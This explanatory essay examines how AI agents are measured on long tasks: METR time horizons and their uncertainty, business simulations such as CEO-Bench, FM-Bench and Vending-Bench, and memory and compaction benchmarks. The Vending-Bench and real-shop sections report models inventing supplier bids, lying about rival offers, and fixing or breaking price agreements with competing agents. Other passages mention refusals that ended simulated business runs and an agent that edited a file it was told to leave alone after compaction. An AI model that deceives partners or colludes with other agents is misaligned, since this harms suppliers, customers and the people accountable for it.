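In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the other 26. Long tasks are also scarcer than short ones, so the upper end of the curve is based on few tasks, most with uncertain lengths.

METR estimates the resulting uncertainty by bootstrapping. It randomly redraws tasks from the existing set, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, does the same with the runs, and recalculates the horizon. The spread of results over many repetitions gives an error range. This works well when the model fails a good share of the tasks. Once a model passes nearly all of them, the 50% point lies near or beyond the longest tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky draws can shift it a lot.

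Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Under the simple formula with β = 1, a model with a 5.3-hour horizon would complete 40% of tasks that take people eight hours, while a model with a 66-hour horizon would complete 89%. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, and Lee reports that David Rein, another METR researcher, called such readings extremely noisy.

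METR has dealt with this by adding tasks and warning readers. Doubling the number of long tasks lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, and harder tasks added in November extended the range again. At current rates, models catch up with each extension within months.

The mix of tasks matters as well as their number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task that took people between two and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* attributes this to the band having only six tasks, mostly from cybersecurity contests. Its author suspects that Anthropic was careful about training hacking skills in early 2025 because they can do harm, so the failures might reflect the company's caution and not the difficulty of a three-hour task. This is a guess, but it shows how a result for two-to-four-hour tasks can depend on the subjects of the few tasks in that band.

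#### Training for the test

According to the same essay, METR's largest source of tasks, HCAST, has published descriptions of all its tasks, sorted by how long they take people. A developer who wanted a longer horizon could train its model on cybersecurity contests and similar exercises without seeing the tasks themselves.

Models may improve faster on METR's tasks than on work that is harder to check, even if nobody cheats. Reinforcement learning works best on problems that a program can check, and METR's tasks are also of this kind because METR needs to score about a thousand runs. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures, apparently beginning with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

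METR keeps some of its tasks private, and it runs openly available models only with hosting companies that store none of the data. These measures protect the tasks, but they don't help if a developer trains a model for many hours on the kind of skill the tasks test, which is programming that can be checked automatically. METR has responded by giving models work whose quality no program can check, such as designing new tests, and on that work the models' lead disappears.

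#### The choice of people

Witkin's complaint that METR's contractors are few and resemble its own staff is partly about the unit of measurement. If another group, such as programmers with less training, took k times as long as the contractors on every task, each t in the formula would become kt and the horizon h would become kh. A model's 27-hour horizon would become 54 hours if people took twice as long. The doubling time would stay the same, because k multiplies both the earlier and later horizons.

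This objection leaves the trend unchanged only if k is the same for short and long tasks, which seems unlikely. Less experienced people probably fall further behind on longer tasks, where a bad early decision does more damage. If they take twice as long as the contractors on a one-hour task and four times as long on a sixteen-hour one, with a steady increase in between, their time is 2 × t^1.25, and a doubling time of 3.6 months on METR's scale becomes about 2.9 months on theirs. Compared with a less skilled group, the models would look further ahead, and their lead would seem to grow faster.

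METR publishes its contractors' backgrounds and doesn't claim that they represent people in general. The small number of people per task remains a weakness, though it affects the estimated lengths of individual tasks more than the trend. When failed attempts were also counted, the time horizons changed much more than the doubling time did.

#### Whether hours are the right scale

Hours might also be the wrong unit. A test can rank two models correctly without measuring how far apart they are, and a small rise in score may reflect a large change in usefulness or almost none. For example, if an agent could find one new antibiotic in a thousand attempts, that would matter a great deal, and raising its success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would matter less than the first discovery.

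A model may need a different amount of extra ability to get from one-hour to two-hour tasks than to get from eight-hour to sixteen-hour tasks. Any judgement about whether AI is speeding up assumes something about how these steps compare. The time horizon curves sharply upwards when plotted in hours, but the same data form a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, and both plots are correct.

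METR compared several curves for the years 2019 to 2025 and found that exponential growth fits the time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. It found no sign that growth was levelling off. A good fit doesn't establish that the hours measure ability.

GPT-5's results suggest that the time a task takes a person only partly measures how difficult it is for a model. Among tasks of similar length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third and always failed at another third, so something other than length was deciding the outcome. A task can take a person all day because it is difficult or because it is tedious, and a tedious task may be easy for a model. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Filan (2026) and Rein discuss why METR uses task length to stand for difficulty. They also discuss *Inventing Temperature*, Hasok Chang's book on how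 scientists arrived at a trustworthy thermometer without a better one to check it against. Researchers who measure AI have a similar problem, but AI ability keeps increasing while they develop the measure.

A more modest defence of measuring tasks in hours is that employers pay for hours. At METR's minimum rate, a one-hour task costs $50 and a 27-hour task $1,350, so an agent with a longer horizon can take on more expensive work at the same success rate. Human time is a very good scale for the price of work but a much weaker one for intelligence.

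### Twenty-seven hours for a newcomer

The 27-hour figure is for a skilled person who is new to the project. Such a person spends much of the time learning the background. A freelancer who takes over the conference in week six may spend a whole day reading old emails to learn which sponsor fell out with the committee and why the caterer wants payment in advance. The organiser of the last four conferences already knows this and would do the same work much faster.

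METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. A professional would need less time for the same tasks, but how much less is uncertain. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate that an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmer whose time METR uses. At that extreme, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take an expert 2.7 hours.

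Data from the companies roughly fit this. With a horizon of 27 hours and β = 1, the formula predicts 90% success on a three-hour task. OpenAI estimates a 46% success rate for its own agents on research tasks of two to four hours, which would correspond to a horizon of about three hours, a ninth of METR's figure. The ratio is close to the tenfold difference between newcomer and insider, but part of it must come from vague instructions and other complications that METR's tasks leave out. The gap also widens when the agent has to be more reliable. Naam finds that the 80% horizons projected from METR's scale are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Those projections are other people's calculations from general ability scores, not METR's own measurements, so his ratios may be somewhat too high or too low.

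An employee deciding which of her own software tasks to give an agent can therefore start from a tenth of METR's 27 hours, if she knows the work well and can check it quickly. This is a first guess at the length of task that the agent would complete half the time. For anything she can't check, she would have to choose the much shorter tasks that agents complete reliably. METR's figure is of very little use for work outside software, where she would learn more by giving an agent a few of last month's jobs and comparing the results with her own.

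## Planning and managing a venture over many months

Comparing an agent with an employee on last month's jobs works only if the jobs ended within the month. The results of a venture usually take longer to appear. A manager who commits money in January may not learn until autumn whether that was wise, and by then other decisions have affected the result too.

### A loss now for a gain later

Suppose a small firm is thinking of hiring a salesperson. Finding and training her costs 10,000 now, and from the fourth month she brings in 3,000 a month after her own pay. At the end of any month m from the third onwards, the firm's total gain or loss from the hire is

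3,000 × (m − 3) − 10,000

| End of month | Total gain or loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | −10,000 |
| 6 | −1,000 |
| 7 | +2,000 |
| 12 | +17,000 |

A manager who looks three or six months ahead refuses to hire the candidate, but one who looks a year ahead hires her. They may agree on every fact about the hire and differ only in how far ahead they look.

The firm also has to survive until she pays for herself. It can't hire her with 8,000 in the bank, and if it hires her with 12,000, it has only 2,000 left for anything that goes wrong in the next three months. It might do better to finish a paid job first and hire her two months later, so the order of the steps matters too.

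She may also sell nothing. If she succeeds with probability p, the average result after a year is 27,000p − 10,000, which is positive when p is above about 37%. A good manager will therefore lose 10,000 on some hires that were sensible when he made them. If she has sold nothing by month five, he should reconsider, counting only her likely sales from then on, because the 10,000 is gone whatever he decides. If the firm is going to close in six months, hiring her loses money even if she does everything right.

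People often plan badly, as the students who misjudged their thesis dates did, and agents seem to benefit when the harness makes them divide up the work. In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave the model GLM-5.2 104 everyday tasks, such as researching a topic on the web and writing a report on the findings. The model scored 0.771 out of 1 when it worked straight through, and 0.804 when the harness first split each task into an ordered list of subtasks. Adding only a final check against the original request did equally well. Using both raised the score to 0.821 but nearly doubled the average time, from 28 minutes to 54. These tasks are useful for studying subgoals, but they take under an hour on average, so they don't test how an agent handles months of losses before a decision becomes profitable.

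### A software company for 500 days

A real venture takes months and nobody can restart it from the same point, so researchers mostly test long planning in simulations. The most detailed of these, *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The score is the cash it holds after 500 simulated days, and the run ends early if cash falls below zero.

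Time advances in one-week steps, and the agent can take any number of actions in each. It sets prices and usage limits, buys advertising, pays for product development and server capacity, negotiates with large clients and posts on simulated social media. It does this by writing Python programs that call 34 tools and search a company database of orders, payments, support tickets and other records.

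The agent sees roughly what a real manager could see. It can't see how satisfied customers are, the most they would pay or what competitors plan. Each simulated customer has a budget and a minimum standard of quality that rises with the price, and subscribes only if the product meets that standard. The agent has to infer all this from cancellations and complaints. Customers' tastes drift, the economy rises and falls, and competitors keep raising expectations. Competitors copy general improvements faster than those aimed at one group of customers.

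A venture pays for advertising and development upfront, but subscription revenue arrives over months. In the best run by Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before growing to $12.6 million.

Each of 16 models played the same simulated world three times. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu rank them by their best run:

| Model | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankrupt runs | Average days survived |
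|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,126 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $70,620 | 1 of 3 | 414 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $64,459 | 1 of 3 | 471 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $59,625 | 2 of 3 | 286 |
| GLM 5.2 | $54,327 | 2 of 3 | 377 |
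| Kimi K2.6 | $43,598 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $38,166 | 1 of 3 | 419 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | 2 of 3 | 401 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 3 of 3 | 136 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 3 of 3 | 137 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 36 |
| Fixed rule, no model | $15,756,408 | | 500 |

Taking the best of three runs makes an unreliable model look better than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190, so its average is about $3.8 million if those count as zero. Fable 5 was steadier than its one bankruptcy suggests. On their *CEO-Bench* web page, the researchers note that one Fable 5 run stopped because of a refusal. The survival times imply that only one of its three runs ended early, so the refusal was apparently counted as the bankruptcy. The researchers also note that Opus 4.8 sometimes replaced Fable 5 in the other two runs because of refusals.

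The fixed rule at the bottom of the table beat every model. It set its prices once, aimed at a single group of customers and spent $6,000 a day on improving the product for them, plus $750 a day on advertising. The rule had two advantages over the models. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu tried 24 versions of it in the same simulated world where they tested the agents, and kept the best. The rule also picked its advertising channel from the simulator's own table, while the agents had to discover which channel worked. Its result is good evidence that a patient, steady plan works well in this world, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary manager would have found one.

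#### How the agents failed

Claude Opus 4.7 soon settled into cutting spending, waiting and protecting its cash, and finished its best run with 7% of the starting money. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first but became passive once it had a financial cushion, and it had lost all its customers by the middle of its best run. GPT-5.5 reached $6.58 million partway through a run, but the only run it completed ended with $33,260.

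The weakest models misunderstood the business from the start. The researchers had every agent forecast its cash four weeks ahead, and in the first month Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were far more accurate than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20. Those three also put less of their advertising money into the best channel than they would have by choosing at random. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on particular customer groups, where competitors were slower to catch up, while Grok 4.20 spent 11%.

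When Chen, Narasimhan and Liu shortened the run to 50 days, every model they tried finished below its starting cash. They conclude that models are weak even at pursuing a short-term goal. Another explanation is that 50 days is too short for the investments to pay off, since the best of Fable 5's longer runs had a large loss at day 30.

The harness made a large difference. The main results come from a simple one that clears the agent's record each week, keeping only its instructions and a memory file that the agent edits. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu also ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and both took far fewer actions per simulated day and did worse. The researchers suspect that the products' built-in instructions, which suit software engineering, caused this, though they couldn't see all the details of either product.

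#### Without a human score

Chen, Narasimhan and Liu tested no people. Their scores compare the models with one another and with a fixed rule, so we don't know whether a typical graduate would have gone bankrupt by spring or an experienced founder would have made $50 million. Their estimate that about $2.2 billion was attainable is not a human baseline either, because they calculated it by assuming that the company wins over every customer group at close to the highest price each would pay, then halving the result to allow for friction.

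Testing people would have been affordable. Paying a person to spend an hour on each of the run's 72 weekly rounds would cost $3,600 at METR's minimum rate, while Fable 5's best run cost $265 in model fees. We would have learned more about how models compare with educated people by testing two or three founders and as many graduates than by testing several more models.

Newer models have since run simulated businesses, but mainly against one another. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents run the farms, roasters and shops of a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. In the latest results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra.

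### Beginners and experts in the manager's job

Two other simulations do have human scores. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *FM-Bench*, had 15 models run a football club for 20 simulated years. The manager buys and sells players, negotiates contracts, pays for training grounds and youth teams, and picks the team. The true ability of the players stays hidden, sellers raise their prices after low bids, and a board can fire the manager. For a completed run with no negative totals, the score is

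18 ln(1 + H/60) + 10 ln(1 + V/40) + 6 ln(1 + M/80)

where H counts honours (100 for winning the league, 20 for a place in the top four), V is the growth in the club's value after inflation, and M is the value of the squad. Because of the logarithms, a modest lead in points can mean a large lead on the pitch or in the bank. If two clubs had the same honours and equally valuable squads, a 16-point gap would mean that one had grown roughly five times as much in value.

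Six people who had never played FM-Bench took the same job. Four did so badly that they used up every restart, and their runs ended between years 8 and 13 with scores from −3.8 to 5.4. The other two completed all 20 years and scored 59.95 and 74.64. Every model completed the 20 years, and Fable 5 averaged 90.94. The best person matched the model in 13th place.

This evidence about people without special training is unusually direct and heavily favours the models, but it is thin, because Wang and colleagues tested only six players in one simulated world and some of them rushed. The best player spent ten hours, or about a minute and a half per decision point, while one of those who failed took an hour and a half in all. Four hours were enough for one player to finish but not for another. The players would probably have done much better on a second attempt, since their main complaint was not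 knowing which decision had caused a bad season. Being fired also lowers the score steeply, so the fired players' near-zero results exaggerate how badly they had run the club until then.

The people made some of the same mistakes as the models. Several of their early decisions seemed harmless but led to losses seasons later. They also did things that Wang and colleagues didn't see the models do. One player reasoned that players' ability grows and money loses value over time, so the club should sign everybody for the maximum five years, and followed this rule for the rest of the game. Another released cheap reserve players, learned why they were needed when the first team got tired, and changed the policy. A third used a language model to write a helper program, so that person's score partly reflects help from AI.

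Models that cut back on slow investments near the end of the game tended to score higher. Fable 5 made 2.4 investments a season in facilities and youth players for most of the game and 0.8 a season in the last four years. Gemini 3.5 Flash increased its rate and was still building in year 19, too late for the investments to return much. Models that left money idle tended to score lower. Claude Opus 4.8 apparently understood this, since in a version where the models ran rival clubs in one league, it wrote in its year 10 notes that it should spend its idle cash on better players. It still finished with about 2,100 million in reserve. With only 15 models, these are loose associations, but Opus 4.8's notes show that an agent can write down a good long-term plan and then not carry it out.

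Wang and colleagues also found that early success predicted little. In one of the three worlds, DeepSeek V4 Pro led after five and ten years but finished twelfth. A test that stopped at year five would have ranked the models quite differently.

Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared models with domain experts in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* and got the opposite result. The player runs the finances of a simulated lending company for 132 months, starting with $15 million. Each month it can bring the accounts up to date, ask for a loan or investment, or do nothing. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. Money arrives one to six months after a successful request, so a request made when the company is nearly broke comes too late.

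Two senior finance professionals, with more than 8 and more than 14 years of experience, completed all 11 simulated years and scored $152.2 million on average. The best of 11 models scored $78.8 million, and fewer than one in five model runs lasted that long. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy worsened. The professionals had raised money early, while conditions were good, and updated the accounts in nearly every month. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months and ran out of cash in every run.

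The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. Han and colleagues had two experts check the simulator's accounts, who have exactly as many years of experience as the two players. If they are the same people, they knew the simulation unusually well. The score also counts investors' money as if the company had earned it. The professionals raised $207.1 million and ended with $136.7 million in cash, which makes up nine tenths of their score, and the score deducts nothing for the share of the company they sold. Newer models would very probably do better than those of March, but these figures don't show whether they would match the professionals.

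### A year of running a vending machine

Vending-Bench, the best-known test of this kind, is simpler. Andon Labs introduced it in 2025 to test how an agent runs one simulated vending machine. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a second version, in which the agent orders stock, sets prices, bargains with suppliers and pays daily fees for a simulated year. This version added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. A run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests listed, according to a slide reproduced by AI Engineer (2026).

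The human comparison for this version is a calculation by Andon Labs, which estimated that a good strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000 including the starting $500. Epoch AI concludes that even top models reach only a small fraction of skilled human performance, but the $63,000 does not come from testing people. A skilled human might make that much, or might trust the wrong supplier and make $9,000.

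Scores have risen quickly. Fable 5 averaged about $5,700, and in August 2026 TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported a record average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, about 18% of the calculated figure. The two averages aren't quite comparable, because Opus 5 was competing with other machines. Its rivals were GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and the three models could email one another (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026).

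Some of the money came from conduct that no employer could accept. Opus 5 invented supplier bids, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and then sold below it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that did not exist, and that it was the only model to start price fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 had behaved better than its predecessor and earned less. A final balance therefore overstates how well an agent would manage a business that has to obey the law and keep its suppliers.

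Vending-Bench also requires less patience than CEO-Bench. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu point out that once an agent finds workable suppliers and products, its balance grows fairly steadily as it restocks, so it rarely has to endure a long period of losses.

### Real shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs tested the idea in a real office in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that the usefulness of models depends on whether they can work for days or weeks without human help, and that a small shop is a good first test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now long outdated, ran the shop. Its tools included web search and a notes tool, and its instructions told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero (Willison, 2025, *Project Vend*). The shop lost money at first, which IntuitionLabs attributes to a discount scheme and other errors.

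The customers in such a shop are real people who want things cheaply, and they can talk to the manager. In another trial, the agents ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices with $1,000 to start, one as shopkeeper and a second as its chief executive. Futurism reports that even with one agent in charge of the other, they ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

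By August 2025 the experiment had grown to seven machines and more than 500 users. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of over $14,000 and stresses that these are not profits. In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to physical retail with two agents named Luna and Mona. In a brief summary, Distill Intelligence credits Mona with 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, some business deals and one event that lost money in return for publicity. The publicity may have justified the loss or may be a poor excuse for it, and it isn't possible to tell which from sales alone. A fair comparison with a person would require someone to run the same shop, with the same customers, for the same length of time.

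### Ten weeks instead of 500 days

The conference lasts ten weeks, so its organiser has perhaps ten weekly reviews, compared with 72 for the head of NovaMind. The organiser still faces decisions like the hire. Suppose a well-known speaker costs 3,000 in week two and attracts 40 extra guests, who each pay 100 between weeks seven and nine. The budget looks worse for more than a month but ends 1,000 better. A cautious agent like Opus 4.7 might refuse the speaker, while the best current models would probably recognise that the fee is worth paying in week two but would be wasted in week nine.

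A graduate organising her first conference might well make the mistakes beginners made in the football game, ignoring small problems because they do no immediate harm. An agent that updates a cash forecast every evening should manage the budget better than she does. A professional organiser is like the finance experts, who raised money before they needed it. She books the hall and approaches sponsors early because she has seen what happens when she leaves it late.

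The committee can hold its conference only once, so an agent that does very well in one run and goes bankrupt in two is a bad choice. It makes sense to let the agent plan and forecast, and to have a person approve anything the committee can't undo, such as paying the hall deposit or buying the train tickets.

Dealing with other people is harder. In CEO-Bench, the agent develops its product by setting a daily budget, so it never has to deal with a designer who promises the brochure by Friday and then forgets. An organiser spends much of her ten weeks assigning such jobs, checking on them and finding somebody else when they fall behind. The office shops come closer, because the agents there had to deal with people who wanted something from them, and the early ones gave away too much. Newer models bargain harder, but some lie to do it. If the agent invents a rival quote to get a discount from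 the hall, the committee will have to answer for it when it tries to book the same weekend next year.

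## Remembering what matters over a long task

Working well with speakers and suppliers depends partly on remembering what they said. In week two, a speaker confirms her train times by email and adds that she has coeliac disease, so she can't eat gluten. In week nine, the caterer asks the organiser to confirm the final menu for 200 people. The caterer doesn't mention the speaker, and her diet hasn't come up since her email. Unless the organiser remembers it unprompted, the speaker may have nothing to eat.

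### One email over seven weeks

In week two the whole email is in the agent's context window, but models tend to underuse details in the middle of a very long text.

By week three, contracts and brochures have nearly filled the context window. Most harnesses then use compaction. When the text reaches roughly 90 to 95% of the window, the harness asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary. If the summary covers the speaker's talk and her train but not her diet, the agent can no longer see that she mentioned it.

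*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what such summaries leave out. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet use. An average of about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, although the harness's instructions explicitly required summaries to keep lasting constraints. The models differed greatly. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked an average of 0.5 rules, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.7.

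They also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a programming agent. Of 269 constraints users had stated, 81% survived the next summary. The summaries dropped only 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but more than a third of the instructions about how to work or what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue. An agent can book trains and rooms for weeks without knowing who has coeliac disease, so it would probably drop that detail.

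If each weekly summary kept a given fact with a probability of 81%, independently of the week before, the fact would survive seven summaries 23% of the time (0.81⁷). Actual losses seem to slow down. In the program-rebuilding test, 69% of the rules remained after the first compaction and about 36% after the tenth, whereas a constant rate of loss would have left only 3%. One likely reason is that the average mixes models that drop nearly everything at once with a model that keeps most of it.

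A summary can also be wrong. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) distinguishes six kinds of compaction error, including omitted facts, distorted facts, lost progress and a distorted goal. For example, "no gluten" could become "vegetarian". *Slipstream* (2026) describes a programming agent that had finished editing one file and was supposed to leave another alone. After compaction, it removed a function from both, and the program broke. The agent could not easily notice the mistake because it was working from the faulty summary.

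Compaction is still useful, and sometimes better than keeping everything. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that compaction raised GPT-5.4's score on one data-analysis test by 6.4 points, though it pushed some weaker agents into repetitive loops. Salle and colleagues found that compacting earlier or later made no measurable difference to the scores of the two models with million-token windows. Their agents worked in files and could reread most of what a summary had left out. The speaker's email is also still in the mailbox, but the agent has to think to look for it.

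#### Notes and searches

A careful agent writes a speaker's diet into a file of notes. The agents in CEO-Bench depended on a file like this. A note survives compaction, but it can go out of date. Suppose the speaker writes in week six that a colleague will give the talk instead. Her email doesn't mention food, but the note now describes somebody who isn't coming, and the agent doesn't know the colleague's diet.

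*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 cases in which a later remark implies that an earlier one is no longer true. In one example, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg and later asks for help planning the week's commute. Each case has three questions. The first is whether the old fact still holds, the second wrongly assumes that it does, and the third is an ordinary request that a model can answer well only if it has noticed the change. The best of the models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right.

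An agent with thousands of messages on file searches them instead of rereading them. A common method converts each passage into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings, and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. A search for "final menu" might return the email about coeliac disease, or it might return the caterer's last ten messages. It can also return an old version of a fact. *StaleBench* (2026) reports that sorting by date largely corrects the top result, except for the facts that change most often, and that the text given to the model can still include both the old and new versions. Search also helps only if the agent uses it before confirming the menu.

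### What people keep

People forget the wording of a text quickly but remember the gist for much longer. In *Sentence Memory*, Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990) had people read short texts and tested their memory up to four days later. By then, people had forgotten the exact wording and their memory of the statements had partly faded, but they remembered the situations described as well as they had at the start. Material without meaning fades much faster. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables and later relearned them. Relearning a list took him about a third less work than learning it the first time if he waited a day, and a fifth less if he waited a month.

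An organiser who remembers in week nine only that a speaker had some problem with food can look up the details, but an agent whose summary omits the diet lacks even that vague memory to prompt a search.

Prospective memory is psychologists' term for remembering to do something at the right time. People are not especially good at it. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) cites a 1984 estimate that such failures account for about half of everyday forgetting. Experts fail at it too, and researchers have linked forgotten cockpit actions to a substantial share of major airline accidents. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) points out that people can also make the opposite mistake and repeat something they have already done.

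People are more likely to carry out an intention if they tie it to a cue, such as a time and place. Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997) asked students to write, within two days of Christmas Eve, a report on how they had spent it. About three quarters of those who had decided in advance when and where they would write it did so, compared with about a third of the others. A professional conference organiser goes further and turns the intention into a habit. She probably sends every speaker the same form, with a line for dietary needs, and passes the answers to the caterer in one list, so she doesn't need to remember any particular speaker's diet. A graduate organising her first conference has no such form and relies more on her memory and calendar.

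### From quizzes to tasks

*LoCoMo* (2024), the best-known early test of models' memory, included people. It asks questions about long conversations between two invented friends, spread over as many as 35 sessions. People scored 87.9 out of 100 on a measure of how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, scored 32.1, but it could see only part of each conversation. *LongMemEval* (2024) followed with 500 questions about a user's past chats and found that commercial assistants became about 30% less accurate when they had to remember facts across many sessions.

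Models have since caught up on LoCoMo. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer memory systems as close to the maximum score. The test is also less reliable than it looked. An independent audit found wrong reference answers for 99 of 1,540 questions, and one automatic grader accepted about 63% of answers that the auditors had deliberately made wrong. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) reports both findings and also criticizes the test's use of direct questions. Unlike the caterer's message, a direct question lets a model know that there is a fact to find, and often which one.

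DolphinBench therefore gives agents tasks to complete. It has three invented users (a chief executive, an engineer and a product manager), each with about 500,000 tokens of messages spanning several years. One user mentions liking a particular café when out early. Later the user says they are out early and asks the agent to order a small latte for pickup, and the agent has to choose the right café without being told which one. The best combination of model, harness and memory system completed 70.67% of the 600 tasks. It used GPT-5.6-Luna with Mem0, a memory product made by the company where Rathi and colleagues work. The same model with its harness's built-in memory completed 65.67%, and Claude Sonnet 5 with built-in memory completed 26.33%.

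The comparison between models is biased in Luna's favour. The researchers kept a task only if Luna passed it twice when given the relevant messages and failed it twice without them. That removed the tasks Luna couldn't do even with perfect memory, but not the ones Sonnet couldn't do.

#### Knowing without acting

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a model remembers a fact and whether it uses it. For example, a user mentions in passing that a cello is in the boot of the taxi, and many messages later writes that they have arrived. The model should remind them about the cello. In a matched test, the researchers added a direct question about where the cello was.

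In conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, GPT-4o, now an old model, answered direct questions about an earlier fact at least 98% of the time. When not asked, it gave a useful reminder of the fact over 90% of the time in the shortest conversations but under 40% of the time in the longest. The fact was in the context window throughout, so a larger window would not have fixed the decline.

GPT-4.1 gave the right warning in 57.4% of cases like the cello one, and in 100% when the user had originally included a general request for a heads-up. The committee could likewise tell its agent to check everybody's diet before it confirms any menu.

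The newest model in the test, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, gave 98.16% of the straightforward reminders, but when the user had already dealt with the problem, it correctly stayed silent only 43.94% of the time. Unnecessary reminders are worth tolerating to avoid a mistake with a coeliac guest's lunch. They are a bigger problem when each one interrupts a busy committee member, who may start to ignore them.

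Liu and Gabriel built this balance into their score. PM-Bench simulates a week in 80 steps, during which the agent goes about ordinary activities and has to complete 81 delayed tasks, such as taking medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. It can check a clock, email and nine other sources, and its menu of actions includes decoys. The score is

Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

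where TP counts the due actions that the agent took, FP those it took when they weren't due, and FN the due actions it missed. An agent that did 60 of the 81 tasks and took 20 wrong actions would score 120 / (120 + 20 + 21), or about 75%.

The best of eight setups let the agent decide whether to receive regular reminders to check its sources. It averaged 65.1% across eight models, and GPT-5.4 reached 79.1% with it. When the harness issued reminders every 30 simulated minutes without giving the agent a choice, wrong actions across the eight models rose from 199 with no reminders to 489, and the average score fell to 57.8%. No setup completed more than half of the tasks that carried over from one day to a later one, though there were only seven of these.

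PM-Bench adapts Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study prospective memory in people, but Liu and Gabriel did not test any people on it. The models' 65% is therefore not evidence that they are worse than a typical graduate, who would probably also miss some of the 81 tasks.

MemoryArena comes closest to the conference. Its 701 tasks average 57 steps, split across sessions, and the agent needs results from earlier sessions to complete later ones. In one group of tasks, the agent plans a trip for several friends who join one at a time. A newcomer may want dinner with another traveler on the second day, or a hotel rated at least two levels above that traveler's. Every system that He and colleagues tested failed all 270 of these trips, and average success rates across all kinds of task were between 9% and 20%.

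The zero partly reflects strict scoring. Each traveller's plan has 30 slots, so an agent with an independent 95% chance of getting each slot right would produce a perfect plan for only about one traveller in five. With partial credit, Gemini 3 Flash satisfied 62% of the constraints. The models tested were small or are now outdated, but a real conference dinner would be judged almost as strictly, because 199 correct meals don't help a coeliac speaker who is served the wrong one.

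### Remedies and their gains

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, added a second agent that monitors the main agent. After each step, the second agent updates a store of requirements, facts and failed attempts, then either sends a short reminder or does nothing. Just before the main agent confirms the menu in week nine, for example, the second agent might remind it to check the speakers' diets.

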